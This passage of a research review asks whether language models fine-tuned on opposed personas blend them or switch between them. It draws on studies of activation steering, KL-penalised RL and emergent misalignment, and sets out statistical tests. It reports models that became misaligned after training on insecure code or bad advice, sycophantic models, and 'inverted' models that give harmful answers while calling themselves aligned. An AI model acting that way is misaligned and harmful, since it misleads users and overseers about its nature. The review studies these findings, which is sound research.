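The trait scores were mostly averages over many responses, rated by a language model on a scale from −4 to 4. An average that moves smoothly could come from responses that all change a little or from a growing share that change completely. Baines and colleagues do give a few single responses from a model trained only on text from before 1930. They asked it how to avoid returning to a distracting place or habit, and applied the conscientiousness suppressor at increasing strengths:

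| Strength | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | A long passage advising the reader to take up an opposite course of life |
| 1 | Three sentences recommending pleasanter surroundings and company |
| 1.5 | A repetitive first-person account of disliking disturbance |
| 2 | "by not going back." |

The response at strength 1 could be read as intermediate, but the responses at higher strengths don't continue in a clear direction. There is also only one sample at each strength, so the variation between samples at the same strength is unknown.

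Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) had earlier used a similar method in *Personality Vector*. They subtracted a pre-trained model's weights from those of a model fine-tuned on a trait, and merged the differences to adjust a model's personality. Other researchers cite this work as evidence that adding traits together can produce behaviour far from the intended persona.

### Straight and curved paths between personas

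Xu, Xu and Wu (*PersonaManifold*, 2026) looked for intermediate characters in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model about 2,000 persona descriptions, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and asked it 40 questions under each one. They then represented each persona as a point in activation space by averaging its activations and subtracting those produced without a persona.

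The points lay close to a curved surface with about 15 to 23 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in an activation. A straight line between two personas can leave this surface and pass through a region with no personas, just as a straight tunnel between two cities runs underground. Xu and colleagues therefore compared straight paths with curved paths through other personas' points.

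For each of 200 pairs of personas, they chose ten points along each path, pushed the model's activations towards each point and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue. They measured coherence as the average similarity between the responses at a point. The results below are for the 50 pairs whose curved paths deviated most from a straight line:

| Position on the path | Coherence, straight path | Coherence, curved path |
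|---|---|---|
| First persona | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Halfway | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Three quarters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Second persona | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Three people also rated 100 of the dialogues from 1 to 5 for how much they seemed to come from a coherent, real person. For the pairs with the largest deviations, the curved paths averaged 3.91 and the straight paths 3.18. Where the two paths nearly coincided, the ratings were almost the same (3.72 and 3.65).

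A higher coherence score doesn't prove that a character is intermediate, because 20 responses from either original persona would also be similar to one another. Personality questionnaires help distinguish these cases. On the curved paths in Llama, 69% of the changes in trait scores from one point to the next went towards the second persona, compared with 52% on the straight paths. These figures still describe a whole path, not individual responses.

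The individual responses that Xu and colleagues quote are more informative. In one case they moved from the pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer and asked how the character would respond to a colleague's public criticism. Halfway along the straight path, the response began, "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism", and then failed to reconcile the two. Halfway along the curved path, the character calmly acknowledged the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting to present evidence. This second response is a single intermediate one that neither the pediatrician nor the lawyer would be likely to write.

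A second case moved from a cautious accountant to an impulsive artist, with 48 hours to decide on a job offer. The character at the straight midpoint was torn between a spreadsheet and an adventure, while the one at the curved midpoint would check the company's finances, visit the city and accept if both seemed right.

These examples show that a model can write as a coherent character between two opposed ones, but not how often it does so, since each is a single response chosen for illustration. Xu and colleagues forced the activations to the midpoint while the model was writing. Fine-tuning on both personas gives the model no comparable push towards the middle, and even if fine-tuning did move the activations along a straight line, the model might contradict itself instead of blending the two characters.

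Adding persona vectors, which are directions in activation space associated with traits, also has a theoretical limit. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) analyses the addition of two such vectors, assuming that trait scores change approximately linearly with activations. If the vectors are at right angles, a suitable strength lets the model express both traits fully. If they point in opposing directions, at least one trait remains weak at any strength. A single fixed shift therefore cannot fully express two opposed personas, whereas a model that switches can express each one fully in different responses.

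### Do personas occupy separate parts of a network?

Blending through a shared weight update would be less likely if each persona had its own weights, because training on one persona would leave the other's weights largely unchanged. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, argue that a model already contains such specialised parts. They recorded which neurons were active on a small set of examples from a persona, scored each weight by its size and by the activity of the neuron feeding it, and set the low-scoring weights to zero. The remaining weights formed a subnetwork for that persona, without any training.

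Many of the tests used the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four pairs of opposites such as introvert and extravert. The best version of the method produced the intended type in Llama-2-13B 75% of the time, after removing 60% of the weights in the affected layers. Another version succeeded 69% of the time when it removed 40% of the weights, but only 44% when it removed 60%.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the removed weights caused the change. Llama-3-8B normally answered as an extraverted, "judging" type, and one subnetwork made it answer as an introverted, "perceiving" type. With this subnetwork, it gave 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones. When they restored the weights of one component of an early layer, it gave 6 perceiving answers and 13 judging ones, but stayed more introverted than extraverted. Most attention layers, which move information between tokens,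 had little effect when restored.

This is good evidence that particular weights influence particular traits, but the subnetworks overlap heavily. Those for opposite traits differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. Some neighbouring types were so alike that the method produced one when it was meant to produce the other. For two such types, the activations near the top of the network had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction.

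For opposed personas, Ye and colleagues also used a version of the method that assigns contested weights to one persona or the other, so some of the separation comes from the method. The complete model may not use the subnetworks one at a time, since all of its weights are normally active. Personas that share so many weights could easily affect each other during fine-tuning, so blending is still possible.

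### Conflicting evidence about one character

A model may also treat mixed data as the work of a single person. In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like, so contradictory examples are contradictory evidence about one character. That character need not be intermediate. A moderate adviser would write neither a cautious answer nor a reckless one, so a moody or sarcastic adviser, or one who is careless only about boats, would better explain finding both.

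The model may also fail to reconcile the evidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, its hidden reasoning had already reached the right answer. Marks and colleagues think the model had a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because it expected the assistant to treat them as trick questions. But it also expected the assistant to be knowledgeable and helpful. They compare the model to an actor who can't turn inconsistent stage directions into a believable character.

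If this is right, the contradictory answer came from one badly specified character, and neither blending nor switching describes it well. However, two personas taking turns within the response would produce similar text, so the example can't rule that out.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, tested how five small and mid-sized models respond when a prompt demands two opposed personas at once and gives both equal authority. They used eight pairs of personas, including a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. Each model answered 20 questions per pair, three times each, and a separate language model classified every response.

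In 45% of the responses, one persona dominated and the other disappeared. Another 30% were compromises, 23% kept the two personas separate within the response, and 2% were refusals. The judge also placed each response on a five-point scale between the personas. 35% of the compromises were not at the midpoint, so only about a fifth of all responses were compromises that were. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

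The wording of the instructions had a large effect. The prompt closest to a direct request for a blended character fused the two sets of traits into one description without naming the personas, and it made dominance more common. Addressing the personas separately made the model more likely to keep them apart.

These models were prompted with the two personas, not fine-tuned on them. The percentages also combine many questions and repeated samples, so they don't show whether a model answered the same question as different personas in different samples. But they show that individual responses can be intermediate, and that models given two opposed personas more often choose one.

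Training can strengthen this preference for consistency. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a model trained to simulate people whose opinions don't fit together neatly, such as a social liberal who supports military spending. The model often settled on one consistent set of views. The paper suggests that this was partly because the training objective penalised contradictions and most people in the data held ideologically aligned opinions.

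Some models reject unusual combinations of traits. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that a model could refuse to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because it treated the description as contradictory. A fine-tuned model may therefore replace one persona with another more readily than it combines them into one character.

### Reinforcement learning usually selects one persona

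Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse to a very narrow set of responses. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The model then maximises:

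average reward − β KL(p‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting model, p is the new one, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution has this form:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The reward for response y is r(x, y), and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The starting model acts as the prior in Bayesian inference, and the rewards act as the evidence.

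Suppose the starting model is an even mixture of a cautious and a reckless persona. Every cautious response earns a reward 0.1 higher than every reckless one. The odds in favour of the cautious persona then become exp(0.1/β) to 1:

| Penalty coefficient β | Odds for the cautious persona | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
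| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | More than 99.99% |

With a coefficient of 0.02, the cautious persona almost completely replaces the reckless one. The remaining reckless responses are as reckless as before, so the two personas have not blended. Even if the cautious persona had started with only 5% of the responses, it would still end up with about 89%.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response that was possible at the start keeps some probability. However, a persona that writes one response in 149 would not appear in most small tests. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of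 its outcome, which makes the outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two personas with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would then write about 53% and 47% of the responses.

Under the formula above, a persona that begins with 5% of the responses and earns the same reward as its rival stays at 5%, so equal rewards don't make a mixture even. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the type and strength of the penalty help determine the training's target distribution. They find that this target tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak or the rewards are equal, so a model can lose variety even when the training works exactly as intended.

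Reinforcement learning can produce a blend if the reward favours one. Suppose cautious and reckless answers both receive a reward of 0.5, while a moderate answer receives 0.7 but makes up only one response in 1,000 at the start. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, the optimal solution gives the moderate answer about 96% of the probability. In practice, the model has to produce some moderate answers during training before it can learn to prefer them. The intermediate character then comes from the reward, whether or not the original data came from two personas.

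### Do lost distinctions between characters amount to blending?

Fine-tuning might also blend personas by damaging a model's ability to keep them separate. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose that training on harmful data does this. They suggest that the model's concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and harmful behaviour become less distinct, so it tells characters apart less finely.

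Their questionnaire study compared the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code. Each of the 100 characters rated 30 statements from 0 to 5, with the temperature set to 0.1.

Costa and Vicente's robustness score, which measures the stability of repeated answers, fell sharply after both kinds of training. Their susceptibility score measures how much the average answers differ between characters. To calculate it, they take the standard deviation of the 100 characters' average ratings for each question, then average the results over all questions.

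Susceptibility rose by an average of 70% after training on insecure code, with increases of 37% to 112% in the four models. If the characters had blended into one, it should have fallen, because their average answers should have become more alike. The ratings also moved away from the middle of the scale. On a personality questionnaire, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were extreme rose from 30% to 60% after training on insecure code, but fell slightly, to 27%, after training on secure code.

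After training on secure code, most answers that varied did so by a single point, but after training on insecure code, about half to three quarters of them varied by at least two. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question received ratings at least four points apart after training on insecure code, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none in the original model. These gaps look more like switching between opposite answers than blending, although they appeared in fewer than 4% of the combinations.

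A simple loss of ability doesn't explain the results. None of the four models had a statistically detectable drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly when it had to look up a number in a table and return it in the questionnaire's format.

The activations give some support to the idea that the model loses distinctions between characters. Costa and Vicente recorded how one of the Qwen models represented 1,000 characters and estimated how many directions accounted for most of the differences between them. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a reduction about 7 percentage points larger than secure code caused. Averaged over all 94 layers, the effect was only about half a percentage point.

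The measure doesn't account for the overall distance between the characters, so they could differ along fewer directions and still be further apart. For example, a model that sorted all the characters into good and bad would lose many distinctions, but it would have two extreme types with nothing in between. That would fit the questionnaire results better than a blend does.

The models' answers without role-play are also hard to explain as a blend of the assistant and a toxic character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness, so a character halfway between the two should rate those statements lower than the assistant does. Most of the models trained on insecure code instead gave high ratings in every moral category, including care and fairness.

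Xiao and colleagues use the similar term "persona collapse" for a different problem, in which a model's simulated people are too much alike. They compared the variation in writing style between personas with the variation between samples from the same persona. Seven models had averages between about 0.2 and 0.5 on their measure, where higher values mean that the personas account for more of the variation. Similar characters could be evidence of blending if their shared style lay between the styles they were supposed to have. But they would be just as similar if the model wrote them all in its default assistant's voice, which would be displacement rather than blending.

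## What can many samples of the same prompt reveal?

The most direct way to tell blending from stochastic switching is to send a model the same prompt many times and see how the responses vary. A blended adviser's caution scores should form one peak, while a switching adviser's should form two. Few researchers have published such results. Two peaks can also appear without a second persona if the question is poorly chosen or the judge is unreliable.

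### Fitting one peak or two

The tester chooses one prompt, draws a hundred or more responses at temperature 1, each in a new conversation, and scores every response on a graded scale. Two statistical methods can then help the tester decide whether the scores have one peak or two.

The dip test compares cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores at or below each value. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. A gap much larger than chance would produce is evidence of more than one peak. The test works best when both peaks are large, and it can easily miss a persona with a weight of 5%.

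The other method compares held-out likelihoods. The tester fits a single bell curve and a mixture of two bell curves to half of the scores, then checks which fit gives the other half a higher probability. The mixture has more adjustable numbers, so it nearly always fits the first half better, but this advantage disappears on the other half if the second peak isn't real.

If half the advisers score about 90 and half about 10, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average, a typical new score is about four times as probable under the two-curve fit as under the best single curve. Ten new scores together are typically about a million times as probable under the two-curve fit.

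Real personas may be much closer together. Two equally common bell curves with the same standard deviation merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Two advisers who average 60 and 45, each with a standard deviation of 10, would therefore produce a single broad peak even if the model switched between them perfectly. Held-out likelihood could still detect the two components, but only with many more samples.

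Two bell curves can also fit the scores better than one when there is only one persona. If most answers score near 100 and a few score lower, the second curve will fit those lower scores. The comparison should therefore include a skewed distribution with one peak.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

Sorting responses into safe and unsafe removes the information these methods need, because a moderate character that sometimes gives unsafe responses can have the same unsafe rate as a model that switches between personas. More samples make the estimate of that rate more precise but can't separate the two explanations.

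The question also has to allow a moderate answer. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used 44 questions to test for misalignment. One is whether a person can go scuba diving without training, which calls for a yes or no, so even a single undecided character could produce two peaks. Another, how to fix the roof of a three-storey building, is a better test because an adviser could recommend all, some or none of the precautions.

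A persona's own answers may vary widely too. Paulo and colleagues trained models on wrong career advice, some of it much worse than the rest. One response recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, while another tells a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A model that imitated this adviser perfectly would produce some middling scores without any blending. Testers should therefore run the same prompt on a model trained on each persona alone, to learn how that persona's scores are distributed.

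Sampling settings can hide a persona completely. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) sampled most of its responses at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once they account for 90% of the probability. If the reckless persona has a weight of 10% and each persona always starts with its own particular word, the temperature reduces the probability of the reckless persona's word to about 4%. The cautious persona's word then has 96%, so top-p removes the reckless persona's word and that persona never appears.

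### How much depends on the judge

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a second language model as a judge to score responses. Many follow Betley and colleagues in using an alignment cutoff of 30 out of 100 and excluding responses that score 50 or lower for coherence. The usual alignment prompt describes 0 as "totally misaligned" and 100 as "totally aligned", but doesn't define any score in between. Without a description of a moderate answer, the judge may give extreme scores too often. The scoring guide in a newer benchmark by Domingues and colleagues describes 50 as a partial case.

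Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on humanlike misalignment often makes claims its evidence can't support. To test how much the judge matters, they scored the same responses in several ways. For a Llama model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the cutoffs counted.

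The cutoffs mattered even more for a model trained on bad legal advice. Its misalignment rate was 26.9% when scores exactly at the cutoffs didn't count and 42.0% when they did, so about 15% of the responses scored exactly at a cutoff. The judge evidently gave round scores more often than others. This can create false peaks in a distribution, which may be mistaken for personas when using a dip test designed for continuous scores.

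Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability. With this method the legal model's rate was 32.7% under either rule. The average is more stable, but it can give a middling score that the judge itself was unlikely to give. An average of 50 can come from a judge that puts all its probability on 50 or from one that splits it evenly between 10 and 90. A tester looking for blends should keep the judge's full distribution for each response and check some of the responses with middling averages by hand.

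The coherence cutoff could also remove evidence of blending. A model that blends two personas might give confused answers, as Xu and colleagues found halfway along their straight paths between personas. If the judge gives those answers low coherence scores, the remaining answers may form two separate peaks.

Training on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues found that 5.9% of coherent responses were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on harmless answers with a scatological theme. A small harmful peak is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a harmful persona from its training data. For their control, Domingues and colleagues trained models on ordinary good answers to the same prompts as the harmful dataset, and found almost no increase in misalignment. This suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause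 the misalignment, though unusual content might.

Later studies address some of the other criticisms. Gupta and colleagues had objected that the standard judge prompt includes the statement "I am worried it might be harmful", which could bias the scores. Paulo and colleagues removed a similar statement and found that their scores barely changed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their safety judge with the standard method on 547,156 responses. Their judge flagged 25.4% of the responses as unsafe, and the standard method flagged 4.3%. Almost all the disagreements were responses flagged only by their judge, which made up 21.3% of all responses.

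The two methods may measure different things. Mukherjee and colleagues' judge checks for specific dangers, such as missing medical warnings, while the standard method measures agreement with human values in general, and a response could be dangerous and still sound well-intentioned. If the methods do measure the same kind of harm and differ only in strictness, then about a fifth of the responses are moderately harmful, which would be some evidence against two widely separated personas.

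Gupta and colleagues anticipate the objection that catastrophic risks may justify acting on weak evidence. They agree that early findings can justify monitoring and further study, but don't think researchers should present them as settled. They also distinguish evidence of what a model does from evidence of why it does it. Two peaks in a score distribution show that a model's responses fall into two groups, but not that the model represents two characters internally.

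### Scores from emergently misaligned models

Most published results are rates or averages over many prompts, so they can't show whether a model gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled eight responses to each of 168 prompts unrelated to the training data. Models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned responses 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

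A change in the average score is just as hard to interpret. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on secure code with models trained on insecure code. The largest difference in mean alignment was 4.4 points, for DeepSeek-V3.1. That difference could arise if every answer became 4.4 points worse, or if about one answer in 23 went from 100 to 0.

Paulo and colleagues published full score distributions, on a scale from 0 to 9. The original OLMo 3 7B model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers scored below 3. The distributions combine ten answers to each of the 44 questions, so they could have two peaks simply because some questions produce harmful answers and others don't.

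They also trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice, which is much closer to the case of two advisers. Training on even a random fifth of this mix produced a misaligned model. However, they report only misalignment rates for the mix.

The best available evidence on single prompts comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which gives the mean and standard deviation of the harmlessness scores for each of 24 prompts. The model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on insecure code, and each prompt had 50 or 100 samples at temperature 1. These are five of the prompts:

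| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck, template version | 100.0 ± 0.3 | 73.7 ± 37.1 |
| Making a quick buck | 97.1 ± 4.1 | 79.8 ± 32.2 |
| Naming one wish | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 32.3 |
| Feeling bored | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 83.0 ± 28.9 |
| Gender roles | 100.0 ± 0.3 | 98.8 ± 4.6 |

The standard deviation of 37.1 in the first row suggests that the scores have more than one peak, because a single-peaked distribution on a scale from 0 to 100 can't have a standard deviation above 33.3. For example, the row's mean and standard deviation would result if a third of the responses scored about 21 and the others about 100.

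This is the most direct sign of switching in these results, but it isn't conclusive. With 50 or 100 samples, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points, and 37.1 is the largest of 24 values. The judge may also have favoured extreme scores. Even two peaks could come from a single unscrupulous character who sometimes suggests a legal way to make money and sometimes an illegal one. Publishing the individual scores could settle whether there are two peaks.

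### Why two traits tell more than one

Because a persona's traits tend to occur together, a tester can also check whether they appear in the same responses. In the roof example, one trait might be recommending a safety harness and the other suggesting a professional roofer. Suppose persona A shows each trait in 90% of its responses, persona B shows each in 10%, and within each persona the traits are independent. If the model switches between the personas with equal weights, the probability that a response shows both is:

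0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

A halfway blend shows each trait in 50% of responses. If the two traits are also independent, both appear in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of responses.

| Traits in the response | Switching | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41% | 25% |
| Only one | 18% | 50% |
| Neither | 41% | 25% |

Each trait appears in half of the responses whether the model blends or switches, so neither trait alone can distinguish the two. With 100 samples from a blend, the share of responses with both traits would typically vary by about 4 percentage points, and 41% would be very unlikely. The method needs only a yes-or-no judgement on each trait, so it can use data that can't be used to look for two peaks.

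In general, switching makes the traits appear together more often than independent traits would, by this amount:

w(1 − w)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

Here w is persona A's weight, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities that A shows each trait, and b₁ and b₂ are the same probabilities for B. The excess is 16 percentage points in the example. It falls to 3 points if A's weight is only 5%, since the traits then appear together in 5% of responses instead of 2%. Detecting such a rare persona would take several hundred samples.

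The two traits may also be correlated within a single character. A longer answer has more room to mention both the harness and the roofer, so a blended adviser whose answers vary in length could produce the same pattern as switching. The tester can estimate this effect from models trained on only one persona. All the samples must come from the same prompt, because some prompts may encourage both traits and others neither.

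Measuring more traits makes the test stronger. Four such traits would all appear together in 33% of responses under switching but only 6% under blending. With two traits, a statistical model of two personas has five unknowns and can fit any result. With four traits, it has nine unknowns and must match 15 independent frequencies, so it can fail to fit the data.

### Survey answers match one at a time

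Surveys can test whether fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce varied opinions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how different groups of Americans answer multiple-choice questions. Each prompt described a group, such as people in the South, and the target was the percentage of the group that chose each option. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's distribution and the model's.

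They measured the remaining error with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make the two distributions equal. These are the results for Llama-3-70B on questions that were not in the training data:

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best simple prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
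| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Two samples of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning therefore made the model's answer distributions much more accurate, and the improvement carried over to new topics and to a survey by a different organisation. This supports the theoretical argument that cross-entropy training favours a mixture over an average opinion. But this training favoured a mixture more than usual, because every prompt came with a full distribution of answers instead of a single response.

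The error measure also treats each question separately. Suppose half of a group supports stricter gun laws and half supports higher taxes. The same people might hold both views, or no one might. A model that gives each answer 50% of the time matches the group perfectly on both questions, even if it chooses each answer independently and produces combinations of opinions that are rare among real people. To test whether the model produces coherent respondents, Suh and colleagues would need to sample answers to several questions together and compare the combinations with real questionnaires.

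### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff and colleagues measured two traits that a malicious character might be expected to share, giving harmful answers and describing itself as harmful. They showed each of their six models 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. They asked about each pair ten times and recorded the majority answer. The harmful-answer column gives the share of 350 questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful:

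| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The inverted models gave harmful answers but identified as aligned. The same division appeared when they asked each model to choose between one of its own answers and an alternative. The financial model chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time, and the insecure-code model only 14%. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model could produce these results by preferring one kind of text, without recognising its own writing. An experiment with Llama 3.1 70B produced the same two groups, with a smaller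 difference between them.

These results suggest that harmful training doesn't always teach a complete malicious character. The inverted models seem to combine harmful advice with the default assistant's view of itself. Such a character would be a blend in that it takes different traits from different personas, though neither trait has to fall between those of the two personas.

Switching could also explain some of the results, because a majority vote hides a less common persona. Suppose a persona that always gives harmful answers and identifies as misaligned has a weight of 10% in the insecure-code model. It would give at least one of ten answers on 65% of questions, as observed, but would almost never win a majority of the ten. Switching is a weaker explanation for the security model, where the persona would need a weight of about 30% to produce at least one harmful answer on 97% of questions,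 and should then have won about 7 of the 150 votes instead of none.

A single weight doesn't fit the coherent models exactly either. To win 96% of the votes, a malicious persona would need a weight of about 80%. At that weight, it would answer almost every question at least once in ten tries, yet 7% to 13% of the questions had no harmful answers. The persona may sometimes give harmless answers, or its weight may depend on the question. The results of the individual votes would show whether the models describe themselves differently from sample to sample.

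### Do harmful rates rise together?

If harmful behaviour spreads beyond the training subject because a single persona becomes more common everywhere, the rate of harmful answers on one subject should predict the rates on others. Data from Mukherjee and colleagues can be used to test this. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that were unsafe or sycophantic (too quick to flatter or agree with the user). They varied settings such as the learning rate and measured how often each model showed the behaviour on the training subject and on other subjects.

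The two rates followed a nearly straight line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. α and β are the line's intercept and slope. When the whole model was trained, almost the same line fitted all five models. For unsafe answers the slope was usually below 1, while sycophancy rates were about equal on all subjects.

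Mukherjee and colleagues don't use this result to compare blending with switching, but the two make different predictions. Suppose training gives a harmful persona the same weight w on every subject, and the default assistant never gives harmful answers. If the harmful persona shows the behaviour in a share h_in of its answers on the training subject and h_out on another, then:

p_in = w h_in and p_out = w h_out, so p_out = (h_out/h_in) p_in

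As training increases w, the untransformed rates follow a straight line through the origin. If the default assistant also sometimes gives harmful answers, the line is still straight but starts at the assistant's rates.

Now suppose the model has a single character with a trait t that training gradually strengthens. On subject d, the severity of an answer is k_d t plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_d, and the judge calls it harmful if it exceeds a cutoff c_d. This gives:

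Φ⁻¹(p_d) = (k_d t − c_d)/σ_d

The transformed rate on every subject is then a linear function of t, so the transformed rates on any two subjects are linearly related. If the transformed rate on another subject is plotted against that on the training subject, the slope is (k_out/σ_out)/(k_in/σ_in), which is below 1 if the trait affects the other subject less strongly than the training subject, relative to the noise. Mukherjee and colleagues found this relation.

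The table compares the predictions for a graded trait with α = −0.6 and β = 0.6, and for a shared weight that gives the same result at the highest rate:

| Rate on the training subject | Other subject, graded trait | Other subject, shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 16% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% |
| 84% | 50% | 62% |
| 98% | 73% | 73% |

The largest difference is about 12 percentage points. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rates of a model they had left out of the fit, the median error was about 10 points, so the data may not separate the two explanations clearly. The sycophancy results don't help distinguish them, because equal rates on every subject fit both. A fair test would fit both formulas to the same runs and compare their errors.

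Training only the last three layers gives stronger evidence against a single shared weight. Mukherjee and colleagues paired these models with models trained only in the first three layers that had nearly the same harmful rate on the training subject. Among pairs where that rate was at least 50%, the late-layer models usually gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. If one persona had the same weight on every subject, the paired models should have had similar harmful rates on the other subjects too. The late-layer models might have learned a different persona, or learned to use the harmful one mainly on the training subject.

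The probit relation doesn't rule out switching in general. Each rate combines many prompts, and each prompt could have its own threshold at which the model switches from a fully safe persona to a fully harmful one. If those thresholds follow a bell curve, the combined rates produce the same straight line as a graded trait would. The relation may also have little to do with personas, since Mukherjee and colleagues also found it for accuracy on a reading comprehension test. Each of their models learned from a single kind of behaviour, not a mixture of two advisers.

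Grading many samples of one prompt at several stages of training would be more informative. If the harmful persona's weight is growing, the harmful peak in the scores should get taller but stay in the same place. If a single character is becoming more harmful, the scores should have one peak that moves toward the harmful end of the scale.

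## Does the wording of the prompt decide which persona answers?

Repeating one prompt can reveal stochastic switching but not cue-driven switching, because the prompt contains the same cues every time. To detect both, a tester has to vary the wording and draw several samples of each version. Experiments that do this show that a small change of wording can completely change what a model does. Cues from harmful training data make harmful answers much more common, but they rarely make every answer harmful.

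### Variation between wordings and between samples

Suppose a tester samples 50 responses to each of 20 rewordings of a question, and 300 of the 1,000 responses come from the reckless adviser. If the model picks an adviser at random, regardless of the wording, the true rate of reckless responses is 30% for every rewording. The observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so most would fall between 17% and 43%. If the wording decides which adviser answers, the rate could be 100% for 6 rewordings and 0% for the other 14.

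Pooling the responses makes the two cases look identical. Each pool contains 300 reckless responses and 700 cautious ones, and a graph of the caution scores has the same two peaks. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to keep the rewordings separate and split the variation into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the true rate for rewording i and p̄ is the overall rate. The left side is the total variation, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in this example. The first term on the right is the variation between rewordings, and the second is the variation between samples of the same rewording. The table adds an intermediate case, where the reckless adviser has a weight of 0.6 for half the rewordings and 0 for the other half.

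| | Stochastic switching | Intermediate case | Cue-driven switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20 at 30% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 0% | 6 at 100%, 14 at 0% |
| Pooled rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of observed rates | 6.5 points | About 30 points | About 46 points |
| Share of variation between rewordings | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Chance that two samples of one rewording come from the same adviser | 58% | 76% | 100% |

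One sample of each rewording would be useless for this purpose, however many rewordings there were, but two could be enough because the last row of the table shows how often the two samples should match.

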